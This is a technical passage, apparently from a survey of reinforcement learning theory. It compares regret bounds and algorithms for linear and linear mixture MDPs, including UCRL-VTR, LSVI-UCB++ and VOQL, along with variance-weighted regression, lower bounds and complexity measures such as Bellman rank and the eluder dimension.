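In the conventions used here, UCRL-VTR's regret is therefore smaller than LSVI-UCB's √(d³H⁴K) by a factor of √d, because it avoids the covering argument. For d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 1, the formulas give 10 million episodes for LSVI-UCB and 1 million for UCRL-VTR, or 100,000 if the transition law is the same at every step. Modi and colleagues' earlier algorithm also tests candidate weights by how well they predict the values of next states, but it uses linear constraints instead of regression. For constant weights and a shared transition law, its bound is d²H⁴/ε² episodes, or 1 million here. The algorithm isn't computationally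 efficient.

It is less clear what the algorithm gains by targeting values. For the bilinear model with d₁ = d₂ = 10, UCRL-VTR treats M as 100 unrelated weights, so its regret bound is of order 100·H√T. MatrixRL uses the matrix structure and gets a bound of about 10·H²√T or 32·H²√T, depending on how regular the features are. This is better in the dimension but worse in the horizon. Comparing these upper bounds doesn't show which kind of target is better. Ayoub and colleagues' lower bound of order H√(dK) leaves a gap of √(dH) to their upper bound. Weighted regression later closed the gap for transition laws that vary by step.

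Value-targeted regression is still the standard way to handle unknown transitions in this setting. Li, Zhao and Zhou (2024), in *Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs*, use a variance-aware version when an adversary may change the rewards between episodes. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) uses the same bonus when the learner must also satisfy constraints. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) adds an offline dataset to the regression. For fixed B, its guarantee is never worse in order than the online rate of d√(H⁴K).

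### Experiments on RiverSwim and WideTree

Ayoub and colleagues tested whether fitting values is enough to learn, and whether the algorithm needs optimism. They used small tabular problems, where planning is exact, and compared six algorithms:

| Model fitted to | Optimistic exploration | ε-greedy exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Next states | UC-MatrixRL | EG-Freq |
| Values | UCRL-VTR | EG-VTR |
| Both | UCRL-Mixed | EG-Mixed |

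An ε-greedy learner picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise plays the action that looks best. The results are averages over 10 runs for the optimistic algorithms and 30 for the ε-greedy ones. The experimenters tuned ε separately for each environment, which gave the ε-greedy algorithms an advantage.

The UCRL-VTR experiments used RiverSwim with S = 3, 4 and 5 states and episodes of 4S steps. The best possible return was between 5.6 and 5.72. UCRL-VTR learned fastest, and 100,000 episodes were barely enough for the other algorithms to find a good policy. EG-VTR, which uses value targets with ε-greedy exploration (ε = 0.01) instead of optimism, had much higher regret than UCRL-VTR and estimated the transition probabilities poorly. It also did worse than EG-Freq, which uses visit frequencies, so value targets are a worse choice than counting when exploration is weak.

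UCRL-Mixed computes both confidence bounds and plans with the tighter one. On RiverSwim it almost always used the bound from value targets, and its regret was nearly identical to UCRL-VTR's. Ayoub and colleagues argue that this happens because a model of next states has to predict every transition accurately, including those that never lead to much reward, so its confidence intervals shrink more slowly.

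WideTree was designed to isolate this effect. In each two-step episode, the first action leads to one of two middle states and the second to one of many final states. The reward is 1 after one middle state and 0 after the other, whatever the second action, so only the first choice matters. All final states below a given middle state have the same value, so the targets contain no information about which of them comes next. UCRL-VTR therefore learned a poor model of the second step, but it quickly achieved low regret. UC-MatrixRL kept exploring the irrelevant second-step transitions and learned more slowly. EG-VTR learned an equally poor model but, with ε = 0.1, continued to pick the wrong first action in about 5% of episodes, so its regret grew linearly.

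The experiments show clearly that low regret doesn't require an accurate model. They are weaker evidence that learning from value targets works better than learning from visit counts, because the six algorithms tested don't include UCB-VI. UC-MatrixRL, the optimistic method based on counts, is close to the older UCRL2, and UCB-VI's smaller bonus might have removed much of the difference in regret. The problems were also very small, with at most 50 weights in RiverSwim, and WideTree was designed to favor UCRL-VTR.

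MuZero, a game-playing program that Schrittwieser and colleagues published at about the same time, also trains its model on values. It was highly competitive on 57 Atari games and on Go, chess and shogi without optimistic exploration. Ayoub and colleagues consider this consistent with their results, since some environments are easy to explore and others, like RiverSwim, are not.

### Comparing the two linear settings

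| | Linear MDP | Linear mixture MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | d features of each state-action pair | d transition laws |
| Unknown at each step | d measures over next states, d reward weights | d weights |
| Result of the regression | Coefficients for one value function | Weights that work for every value function |
| Regression input | φ(s,a) | φ_V(s,a) |
| Targets from old episodes | New in every episode | Fixed |
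| Data in memory | All past transitions | One d × d matrix and one vector per step |
| Basic algorithm's regret | √(d³H⁴K) | √(d²H⁴K) |
| d for a tabular MDP | SA | S²A |

Unlike LSVI-UCB, UCRL-VTR can discard a transition after adding it to Λₕ and cₕ, because neither its input nor its target will ever change.

UCRL-VTR's drawback is the amount of computation that planning takes. To evaluate Q̂ₕ at one state-action pair, the learner needs φ_V̂, which averages V̂ₕ₊₁ over all possible next states under each of the d laws. Each of those values requires an average at the following step, so a full sweep takes about dS²A operations per step. With 30 on/off switches and 4 actions, that is more than 10¹⁸ operations for each law, while LSVI-UCB only needs V̂ at the next states it has seen.

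The learner needs much less computation if every component is the product of a factor that depends on s′ and a factor that depends on (s,a). Summing over next states then gives a single vector of d numbers per step, which the learner can reuse for every state-action pair. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* shows that planning takes time polynomial in d, and linear in A and T, if an integration routine can compute this vector from the values at a limited number of states. The bilinear model has this structure, but a set of arbitrary simulators generally doesn't.

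Zhou and colleagues point out that neither linear MDPs nor linear mixture MDPs contain the other class. Suppose the state s is a real number, the action a is any nonzero real number, and there are d transition laws. Under the i-th law, the next state is Gaussian with mean s + i and standard deviation |a|. A weighted sum of these laws gives a linear mixture MDP with d weights. It is not a linear MDP for any finite number of features, because the next-state distributions from different states are shifted copies of one another, and no finite set of measures can be combined linearly to produce all of them.

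Zhou and colleagues give the topic model as an example of a linear MDP that is not a linear mixture MDP, because a linear mixture learner would need to know the topics to compute φ_V. Modi and colleagues, however, describe linear MDPs as a special case of their own model, in which the component laws do not depend on the state or action. The two statements are compatible because the topic model does have the form of a mixture. Modi and colleagues compare only the form of the transition law, while Zhou and colleagues also consider what the learner knows.

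A tabular MDP is a linear MDP with d = SA and a linear mixture MDP with d = S²A. The mixture dimension is larger because it needs one component for every triple (s,a,s′), with the probability P(s′|s,a) as its weight. The input φ_V(s,a) then contains the values V(s′) of all S next states in the positions that belong to (s,a), and zeros elsewhere.

A table with 100 states and 4 actions has d = 400 as a linear MDP and d = 40,000 as a linear mixture MDP. For H = 10 and ε = 1, the formula d²H⁴/ε² gives 16 trillion episodes for UCRL-VTR, 25 times as many as LSVI-UCB needs. UCRL-VTR's bound grows with d² rather than d³, but its d is 100 times larger, which outweighs that advantage. A linear mixture model helps when the learner starts with a few good candidate transition laws, which the tabular setting doesn't provide.

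## Weighted regression and the optimal rates

UCRL-VTR and LSVI-UCB use bonuses wide enough for next-state values that range from 0 to H at every step. In tabular MDPs, variance-based bonuses save a factor of √H because the variances along an episode add up to at most about H². The average variance per step is then at most about H, so the typical noise in a regression target has size √H, while the bonuses for plain ridge regression allow for noise of size H.

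To use this, a regression needs a confidence bound that depends on the variance, and it has to give noisy observations less weight.

### Why equal weights waste data

UCB-VI keeps a separate average for each cell, so all the observations in one average come from the same distribution. A linear regression pools observations from different states and actions, and the noise in these observations can vary a lot.

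Suppose a learner estimates a single number from 100 observations with standard deviation 10 and another 100 with standard deviation 1. The plain average of all 200 has a standard deviation of 0.50, five times the 0.10 the learner would get by discarding the noisy half. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its variance gives 0.0995, slightly better than discarding the noisy half.

Weighted ridge regression does the same for vectors. It picks the θ that minimizes

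Σᵢ (xᵢᵀθ − yᵢ)²/σ̄ᵢ² + λ‖θ‖²,

where σ̄ᵢ is an upper bound on the standard deviation of the noise in yᵢ. Dividing xᵢ and yᵢ by σ̄ᵢ and running ordinary ridge regression gives the same answer. The Gram matrix becomes Λ = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ/σ̄ᵢ², so a precise observation adds more to it than a noisy one.

### A confidence bound that uses the variance

Weights alone don't narrow the confidence intervals, because the self-normalized bound depends on the range of the noise and ignores its variance. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári proved a Bernstein version. If the noise stays between −R and R and has variance at most σ², then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n at once,

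√(ZᵀΛ⁻¹Z) ≤ 8σ√( d·log(1 + n/(dλ))·log(4n²/δ) ) + 4R·log(4n²/δ),

for features of length at most 1. The old bound was of order R√d, and this one is of order σ√d + R.

The proof follows the quantity W = ZᵀΛ⁻¹Z from one observation to the next. If the new observation has features x, noise η and uncertainty norm u, then W grows by at most

2η·xᵀΛ⁻¹Z/(1 + u²) + η²u²/(1 + u²).

The term with η² is at most σ²u² on average, and the elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of these terms by about σ²d. The term with 2η is a single number with mean zero given the past, so Freedman's inequality, a Bernstein bound for dependent sums, applies. If β is the bound on √W, the 2η terms add up to at most about βσ√d + βR. Solving β² ≈ σ²d + βσ√d + βR gives β of order σ√d + R, where the dimension d affects only the variance term and R measures the largest single jump.

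The new bound improves only the rate, and its constants are much worse than those of the ordinary self-normalized bound. For d = 10, R = 10, σ² = 10, λ = 1 and a million observations at 95% confidence, the new bound is about 2,800 and the ordinary one is about 110.

In linear bandits where the learner observes the variance σₜ² of each reward's noise, weighted OFUL has regret of order R√(dT) + d√(Σσₜ²), compared with Rd√T for OFUL. With d = 100, R = 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, these expressions equal 20,000 and 100,000.

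### UCRL-VTR+

The learner in a linear mixture MDP does not know the variances, but it can estimate them, because the variance of the next state's value is E[V²] − (E[V])² and the same d weights determine both expectations. In the patient example with two simulators, the average next value was 8 in one and 3 in the other, with true weights 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose the averages of the squared value are 68 and 13. Then E[V²] = 0.7 × 68 + 0.3 × 13 = 51.5, and the variance is 51.5 − 6.5² = 9.25.

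UCRL-VTR+ therefore runs an additional ridge regression whose targets are the squared values V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)². It combines this with the ordinary value regression to estimate the variance, adds a margin for estimation error, and sets

σ̄² = max{ H²/d, estimated variance + margin }.

After division by σ̄, the noise has variance at most 1, and the floor H²/d on σ̄² keeps it between −√d and √d. So σ√d + R is at most 2√d, and the confidence width β is of order √d, compared with H√d for UCRL-VTR. The factor H now enters through σ̄, which is large only where the next state's value has high variance or the estimate of that variance is still uncertain.

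The regret is again at most a sum of bonuses, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits it:

Σ β·σ̄·u(x/σ̄) ≤ β·√(Σ σ̄²)·√(Σ u(x/σ̄)²), summed over all episodes and steps.

The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of squared uncertainties by about dH. By the law of total variance, the estimated variances add up to about H²K, and the floor adds H³K/d. The result is

√d × √(H²K + H³K/d) × √(dH) = √(d²H³K + dH⁴K).

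If d ≥ H, this is of order d√(H³K), or dH√T. Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári's full bound also includes d²H³ + d³H², which does not grow with K, so for d = H = 10 the bound reaches its optimal order only after about 200,000 episodes.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu, Chen and Huang, 2022) sharpened the Bernstein bound. In the proof above, W jumps at an observation only if its noise and its uncertainty norm are both large, so R can be the largest product of the two. An algorithm can then drop the floor H²/d and raise σ̄ only for observations in unfamiliar directions. According to the paper, this removes the condition d ≥ H for linear mixture MDPs.

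### The matching lower bound

The hard problem for linear mixture MDPs combines the cube of sign vectors from the linear bandit with the rare events of the tabular lower bound. The learner walks along a chain of states that pay nothing. At each step h it picks a vector a of d − 1 signs, and with probability

1/H + μₕᵀa

it jumps to a goal state that pays 1 at every remaining step. Otherwise it moves on to the next state in the chain. The entries of μₕ are +Δ or −Δ, with unknown signs that differ from step to step, and Δ is about 1/√(HK), up to a constant.

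A jump that happens about once in H tries has a variance of about 1/H, so its frequency over K episodes has a standard error of about 1/√(HK). This is as large as Δ, and the learner gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong. In the first half of the episode, each wrong sign lowers the chance of a jump by 2Δ, and a jump there is worth at least H/2. The learner is still on the chain halfway through with probability about 0.6. Adding up over d − 1 signs, H/2 steps and K episodes gives regret of order

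d × H × K × Δ × H = d√(H³K).

The same problem is a linear MDP with d + 1 features, so the bound holds for linear MDPs too. The problem has only H + 2 states but 2^(d−1) actions.

### Removing the covering cost in linear MDPs

Weighting alone would remove only a factor of √H from LSVI-UCB's regret bound of √(d³H⁴K). The bound would still be a factor of √d above the lower bound, because LSVI-UCB recomputes its old targets with a V̂ estimated from the same data, so its proof needs a union bound over a cover of about exp(d²) value functions. ELEANOR (Zanette and colleagues, 2020) avoids the extra √d by using no bonuses and enforcing optimism only at the starting state, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently.

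He, Zhao and colleagues kept the bonuses in their algorithm LSVI-UCB++ (*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, 2022). Their analysis splits V̂ into V⋆ and the correction V̂ − V⋆, as Azar and colleagues did for tabular MDPs. V⋆ does not depend on the data, so the Bernstein bound applies to it without a cover. The correction needs a cover, but it and its noise shrink as the learner improves.

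A union bound over N functions multiplies the squared error by about log N, which is of order d³H for the value functions of LSVI-UCB++. The algorithm therefore sets σ̄² to at least d³H times an upper bound on the variance of the correction. Dividing by σ̄ reduces that variance to at most 1/(d³H), which cancels the factor d³H from the union bound. The squared error from the correction is then of order one, compared with order d for the part from V⋆.

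The learner can't compute the variance of V̂ − V⋆ because it doesn't know V⋆. So it also computes a pessimistic estimate V̌ by subtracting the bonus instead of adding it. With high probability V̌ ≤ V⋆ ≤ V̂, so the variance of V̂ − V⋆ is at most 2H times the expected gap between V̂ and V̌, which the learner can estimate by regression.

Another difficulty, which UCRL-VTR+ does not have, is that the learner fixes an observation's weight when it makes the observation but keeps recomputing the target. If V̂ rose later, an old observation could become noisier than its weight allows. LSVI-UCB++ prevents this by setting Q̂ to the minimum of the new and previous estimates, so V̂ never increases.

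This makes V̂ a minimum of many functions, each with its own d + d² parameters. If the algorithm updated V̂ in every episode, log N would grow linearly with K and the guarantee would be useless. The algorithm therefore updates V̂ only when the determinant of the Gram matrix for some step has doubled since the last update. For d = H = 10 and 100,000 episodes, it makes at most about 1,660 updates.

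*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) had already used a similar rule to limit how often LSVI-UCB changes its policy. In LSVI-UCB++, the proof also depends on the rule. The rule changes the run time from order d²AHK² to d⁴AH³K, which is faster once K exceeds about d²H².

LSVI-UCB++ has regret Õ(d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸), whose first term matches the lower bound. Agarwal, Jin and Zhang (2022) independently obtained the same leading term with *VOQL* (variance-weighted optimistic Q-learning). VOQL also separates V⋆ from the correction, but it controls the variances with additional value estimates that are deliberately too high or too low. It fits these estimates by unweighted regression, so errors in the weights can't feed back into them, and in some episodes it acts on the estimate that is too high. VOQL also works for many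 nonlinear function classes. For linear MDPs with total reward at most 1 per episode, its regret is Õ(d√(HK) + d⁶H⁵), which becomes Õ(d√(H³K) + d⁶H⁶) in the conventions used here.

### An error and its repair

Hu and colleagues had announced the optimal rate for linear MDPs earlier in 2022, with an algorithm called LSVI-UCB+. Its weights relied on an "over-optimistic" value function that was supposed to stay above all later optimistic value functions. The proof of this property has an invalid step, so the variance bounds used to set the weights might be too small for later targets. The LSVI-UCB++ and VOQL papers both point out the error. Hu and colleagues then replaced the over-optimistic function with the rarely updated one from LSVI-UCB++ and credited the two other papers with the first valid proofs. The repaired algorithm has regret Õ(d√(H³K) + d⁹H⁶).

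*A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended the approach of LSVI-UCB++ to general function classes. The algorithm's regret is nearly constant when the MDP is deterministic and matches the optimal rate for linear MDPs.

### The rates side by side

The last column gives the number of episodes at which each regret bound, including its lower-order terms, guarantees an average loss of at most ε = 1 when d = H = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

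| Setting | Algorithm | Regret | Run time | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | MVP | √(SAH³K) | S²AH per update | 4 × 10⁵ (S = 100, A = 4) |
| | Lower bound | √(SAH³K) | | |
| Linear mixture | UCRL-VTR | d√(H⁴K) | poly(d)·AHK with an integration routine | 10⁶ |
| | UCRL-VTR+ | √(d²H³K + dH⁴K) + d²H³ + d³H² | poly(d)·AHK with an integration routine | 5 × 10⁵ |
| | Lower bound | d√(H³K) | | |
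| Linear | LSVI-UCB | √(d³H⁴K) | d²AHK² | 10⁷ |
| | ELEANOR | d√(H⁴K) | no efficient method known | 10⁶ |
| | LSVI-UCB+ (repaired) | d√(H³K) + d⁹H⁶ | d²AHK² | 10¹⁵ |
| | LSVI-UCB++ | d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸ | d⁴AH³K | 10¹⁵ |
| | VOQL | d√(H³K) + d⁶H⁶ | efficient with a regression routine | 10¹² |
| | Lower bound | d√(H³K) | | |

In this example, the older LSVI-UCB has a better guarantee than the optimal linear MDP algorithms at any accuracy of practical interest, because their bounds have large burn-in terms. By the leading terms alone, LSVI-UCB needs d³H⁴/ε² = 10⁷ episodes and the optimal algorithms need d²H³/ε² = 10⁵. With the burn-in terms included, the bound for LSVI-UCB++ falls below the bound for LSVI-UCB only after about 10²³ episodes, when both guarantee an average loss of 10⁻⁸. For VOQL, the crossover comes at about 10¹⁷ episodes and an average loss of 10⁻⁵.

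These large terms may reflect the proofs more than the algorithms, as with UCB-VI, and nobody has shown that they are necessary. MVP removed the burn-in for tabular MDPs, but the corresponding problem for linear MDPs is still open.

### What the optimal linear rate costs on a table

With one-hot features, a tabular MDP is a linear MDP with d = SA, and the optimal linear rate becomes

d√(H³K) = SA√(H³K).

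This is √(SA) times the tabular rate √(SAH³K). With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the regret is 20 times larger, so the learner needs 160 million episodes instead of 400,000 to reach ε = 1.

This is consistent with both lower bounds, because a minimax rate describes the hardest problem in a class. The hard linear problem has exponentially many actions that share d unknown parameters, and a tabular MDP with one-hot features does not have this structure. A tabular method is the better choice when the MDP is known to be tabular.

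### Bounds that barely depend on the horizon

Some problems have many steps but little total reward, such as a game with a single win or loss at the end. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, the rates above shrink by a factor of H, and the optimal linear rate is d√(HK). The remaining √H comes from having to learn a separate transition law for each step. If the law is the same at every step, the learner can pool data across steps, and the polynomial dependence on H can disappear. Such bounds are called horizon-free, although most still contain logarithms of H.

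For tabular MDPs, the best horizon-free regret is of order √(SAK) + S²A. For linear mixture MDPs, Zhou and Gu's HF-UCRL-VTR+ (2022) is computationally efficient and has regret with leading term d√K. The algorithms for both settings estimate one transition model and use it at every step.

This approach doesn't carry over to linear MDPs, where the learner can't estimate the transition law and instead runs regressions for particular value functions. The optimal values change from step to step even if the law does not, and each value function has its own variances and therefore its own regression weights. Pooling data from all steps then gives H different Gram matrices, and the elliptical potential lemma no longer applies directly.

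*Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) got around this by showing that the total change in the optimal values over the steps is at most polynomial in d. Its algorithm has regret Õ(d^5.5·√K + d^6.5) but isn't computationally efficient. The leading term is smaller than VOQL's d√(HK) only if H exceeds d⁹, which is a billion steps for d = 10. The result shows that a horizon-free rate is possible in linear MDPs, but its power of d is probably far from optimal.

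### Logarithmic regret when the best action is clearly better

Regret can grow more slowly than √K when wrong actions are clearly worse than the best one. The gap of an action is V⋆ₕ(s) − Q⋆ₕ(s,a), and Δmin is the smallest positive gap over all states, actions and steps. If Δmin is positive, regret can grow logarithmically in K.

He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved the first logarithmic regret bounds for linear and linear mixture MDPs. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most d³H⁵/Δmin for LSVI-UCB and d²H⁵/Δmin for UCRL-VTR. Neither algorithm needs to know Δmin. Their lower bound is only dH/Δmin.

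Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, obtained a better bound for a slightly modified LSVI-UCB++:

Õ(d²H³/Δmin + d⁶H⁵).

Let L be the number of episodes in which the learner makes at least one mistake, meaning that it picks a suboptimal action. An episode loses nothing before its first mistake. At that mistake, the optimistic estimate exceeds the true value of the learner's policy by at least Δmin. If X is the sum of these excesses over the L episodes, then X ≥ L·Δmin, and the regret is at most about X. The variance-weighted analysis, applied only to the part of each episode that follows the first mistake, gives

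X ≤ d√(H³L) + d⁶H⁵, up to constants and logarithms.

Substituting L ≤ X/Δmin and solving for X gives the regret bound. The elliptical potential lemma doesn't directly apply to a subset of the episodes, so the proof builds a second Gram matrix from those episodes alone. This matrix contains less data, so its uncertainty norms are larger and can replace the original ones in the upper bound.

For d = H = 10 and Δmin = 0.1, the leading term is 10⁶, which is less than d√(H³K) once K exceeds 10 million. The constant term d⁶H⁵ is again large, at 10¹¹, so the new bound improves on the one for LSVI-UCB only for gaps below about 0.001.

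The 2026 paper also proves two lower bounds. Any algorithm has expected regret of at least order dH³·log K/Δmin on some linear MDP, so the factor H³ is unavoidable. For algorithms that combine ridge regression with the bonus β·u, including LSVI-UCB and LSVI-UCB++, the lower bound is d²H³/Δmin. An algorithm that removes the remaining factor of d, if one exists, must explore in some other way.

In the paper's experiments, LSVI-UCB++ had lower regret than the other algorithms tested, and its regret grew roughly logarithmically. This is some evidence that its huge burn-in term comes from the proof.

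Gap-dependent bounds are less useful in large state spaces because Δmin is a minimum over all states, including those the learner almost never visits. A single state whose two best actions have nearly equal values makes Δmin tiny, and with continuous states it is often zero.

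## The low-rank structure the three settings share

The regret proofs for all three settings bound the number of large errors in terms of d, the number of cells or features. The bound comes from a structure the settings share, not from ridge regression. In each setting, the error that a candidate value function or model makes on data from some policy is an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, one that depends on the policy and one that depends on the candidate.

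*Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) builds a general theory on this property. The theory explains why tabular and linear MDPs are learnable and also covers problems outside both settings.

### The error of a candidate value function

A candidate f guesses Q⋆ at every step. Its average Bellman error at step h, on data from a policy π, is

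E_π[ fₕ(s,a) − rₕ(s,a) − maxₐ′ fₕ₊₁(s′,a′) ].

The Bellman error of a candidate value function f at step h is the value f predicts at step h minus the sum of the reward and the best value f predicts at step h+1. It is averaged over the states and actions that a given policy reaches. For Q⋆ this average is zero under every policy. If π is the greedy policy for f, the average errors under π at the H steps add up to the total reward that f predicts minus the expected total that π earns. So if f overestimates the total reward of π, its average error under π is positive at some step.

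In a linear MDP, take a linear candidate, fₕ = φᵀwₕ. The Bellman backup of fₕ₊₁ is linear too, with some weight vector vₕ, so the error is

E_π[ φ(s,a) ]ᵀ (wₕ − vₕ).

The first vector is the average feature vector under π, and the second depends only on f. In the patient example, the next value averages 8 over the records that follow a good response and 3 over those that follow a bad one. Ignoring the reward, a candidate that puts these averages at 5 and 10 predicts 6.5 for the treatment with φ = (0.7, 0.3), which happens to be right. For the treatment with φ = (0.4, 0.6), it predicts 8 when the true value is 5. A candidate that is right about both treatments must have both averages right, so it is also right about every other treatment.

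With one-hot features, the first vector lists the probability that π visits each state-action pair, and the second lists the candidate's error at each pair. The dimension is SA.

Jiang and colleagues use a slightly different error. The policy π plays up to step h−1, and the candidate's own preferred action follows at step h. The error is then an average of some function g of the state at step h. In a linear MDP this state comes from the distribution φᵀμₕ₋₁, so the average equals

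E_π[ φ(sₕ₋₁,aₕ₋₁) ]ᵀ Σ g(s′)μₕ₋₁(s′), summed over s′.

This holds for any g, so the candidates no longer have to be linear. *FLAMBE* (2020) uses the same factorization when the learner doesn't know φ.

At each step, the errors of all candidates under all candidates' policies form a matrix. The Bellman rank is the largest rank of these matrices. It is at most S for a tabular MDP and at most d for a linear MDP. It is also small in some problems outside the three settings. If a robot moves on a grid and sees only camera images, the Bellman rank is at most the number of grid positions, however many images there are. For the linear quadratic regulator with d state variables, which is not a linear MDP, it is at most d² + 1.

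### Only about d surprises

Jiang and colleagues' algorithm is OLIVE (optimism led iterative value-function elimination). It starts with a finite class of N candidates that includes Q⋆ and repeats three steps:

1. Pick the surviving candidate that predicts the highest total reward.
2. Play its policy and estimate its Bellman error at each step. If the errors add up to almost nothing, stop and return this policy.
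3. Otherwise choose a step h with a large error. Collect more episodes with the same policy but a random action at step h, and discard every candidate whose average Bellman error on these data is far from zero.

The algorithm never eliminates Q⋆. When it stops, the chosen candidate predicts at least as much value as Q⋆ does and its prediction is accurate, so its policy is nearly optimal.

Without sampling error, each round that tested step h used a policy with some vector x, and every survivor has a vector w with xᵀw = 0 for all of these x. If a survivor's own policy leads to a nonzero error at step h, that policy's vector cannot be a linear combination of the earlier ones. At most d vectors can be linearly independent, so this happens at most d times per step and dH times in all, which is why the algorithm stops soon. With sampling error, the inner products are only close to zero, and a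 volume argument much like the elliptical potential lemma adds a logarithmic factor.

Jiang and colleagues assume a total reward of at most 1. If rewards can instead be up to 1 at each step, their bound for Bellman rank d becomes of order d²H⁵A·log N/ε² episodes. The factor A comes from the random action in the third step. In the table with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, log N is about SAH = 4,000, since the candidates must cover every possible Q table. The formula then gives 16 trillion episodes for ε = 1, compared with 400,000 for MVP.

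### Why linear mixtures need a different test

Consider a linear mixture MDP with two known laws, P₁ and P₂, where the true law is pP₁ + (1 − p)P₂. A candidate is a weight p′ together with the value function V′ that is optimal for it. Its Bellman error is

(p′ − p) × E_π[ average of V′ under P₁ − average of V′ under P₂ ].

Only one number is unknown, but the second factor depends on both the policy and the candidate, so the error does not split into one vector for the policy and one for the candidate. The rank of the error matrix can therefore grow with the number of candidates. Foster and Rakhlin list linear mixture MDPs among the problems with low Bellman rank, while *Bilinear Classes* places them outside it, which this calculation supports.

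The fix is to test every candidate with the same value function V, namely that of the candidate whose policy collected the data. The error of p′ is then p′ − p times a number that does not depend on p′. With d laws it is

E_π[ φ_V(s,a) ]ᵀ (θ′ − θ),

which again is an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors. UCRL-VTR does the same thing when it keeps the targets of old episodes fixed. The test needs a candidate model, because a value function alone does not predict the average of some other function V.

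*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) had already defined a rank for models. The paper's test compares the next states that a candidate model predicts with the observed ones, using the function from a given class that shows the largest difference. The witness rank is the dimension in which these differences factorize. It is never larger than the Bellman rank and can be exponentially smaller. Suppose a state consists of 30 on/off switches, and each switch's next position depends only on the action and one other switch. With 4 actions and 10 steps, the model has 4,800 parameters, although there are a billion states. Sun and colleagues proved that on some problems of this kind, algorithms that access states only through the values of candidate Q-functions need on the order of 2^H episodes, while a model-based algorithm needs only polynomially many.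 The model-based algorithm needs a stronger assumption, however, because its class must contain the true transition law and not just Q⋆.

Linear mixtures don't fit witness rank either, according to *Bilinear Classes*. This is probably because the most revealing test function depends on both the candidate and the policy, which brings back the same problem.

*Bilinear Classes* therefore leaves the choice of test open. A problem belongs to the class if Q⋆ is among the candidates and there are vectors X(f) and W(g) such that

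- the Bellman error of each candidate f, on data from its own policy, is at most |X(f)ᵀ(W(f) − W(f⋆))|, where f⋆ is the true candidate, and
- the learner can compute some test, which may depend on f, whose average on the data from f is X(f)ᵀ(W(g) − W(f⋆)) for every candidate g, up to sign.

The second condition lets the algorithm, BiLin-UCB, test all candidates at once with one dataset. BiLin-UCB uses only this test and does not require X or W as input. The proof applies the elliptical potential lemma to the vectors X(f).

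| | X, from the policy | W, from the candidate | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular MDP | Probability of visiting each pair | Error at each pair | SA |
| Linear MDP | Average of φ | Weights minus weights of the backup | d |
| Linear mixture MDP | Average of φ_V | Mixture weights | d |

### Three broader measures

**Eluder dimension.** Russo and Van Roy introduced this measure in 2013 for bandits with nonlinear reward functions. A point is ε-independent of earlier points if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier points but differ by more than ε at the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is independent of its predecessors. It generalizes the number of linearly independent vectors. For linear functions with a d-dimensional weight vector of length at most B, it is of order d·log(B/ε), according to *A Few Expert Queries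 Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022). Up to logarithms, this gives SA for a table and d for both linear settings. In linear mixtures, the class contains the predictions φ_Vᵀθ. The eluder dimension can be large even for very simple classes. If each of 1,000 functions equals 1 at its own point and 0 elsewhere, it is 999, because a learner can rule out the points only one at a time. For a single neuron that outputs max(0, φᵀθ), it is exponential in d, as Foster and Rakhlin show. Few classes beyond linear functions and monotone transformations of them have a small eluder dimension.

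**Bellman-eluder dimension.** *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) applies the same idea to Bellman errors and replaces points with the distributions that policies induce. A policy is independent of earlier ones if some candidate value function has a small average Bellman error on all the earlier ones but a large error on the new one. Problems with low Bellman rank or low eluder dimension also have low Bellman-eluder dimension. The dimension is about SA for a tabular MDP and d for a linear MDP. Like Bellman rank, it gives no useful bound for linear mixtures, because it measures the errors of value functions. The Bellman-eluder and bilinear frameworks each cover problems that the other does not. For value functions that are monotone transformations of linear ones, the Bellman-eluder dimension is about d, while the corresponding dimension in the bilinear framework is at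 least of order d².

**Decision-estimation coefficient.** *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) measures the trade between losing reward and gaining information. Let M̄ be the learner's current estimate of the environment. The coefficient is

min_p max_M E[ (best value in M) − (value of π in M) − γ·D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ], with π drawn from p,

where p is a distribution over policies, M ranges over all candidate environments, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the episodes that π produces in M and in M̄. If the coefficient is small, the learner can choose p so that, whatever the true environment is, it either loses little or sees data that clearly contradict M̄. For total rewards of at most 1, the coefficient is at most of order H²d/γ in a bilinear class of dimension d whose tests use the candidate's own policy, as they do in all three settings.

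Regret is then at most K times the coefficient plus γ times the total estimation error. For linear mixtures, the estimation error is about dH, and the best γ gives regret of order d√(H⁵K) in the conventions used here, a factor of H above the optimal rate. For linear MDPs, the coefficient is just as small, but the bound may be useless because it requires estimating the whole transition law, which LSVI-UCB does not need to estimate. Model-free versions of the coefficient avoid this problem. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) gives one of order Hd/γ when the Bellman-eluder dimension is d, with 1/γ as the trade-off parameter.

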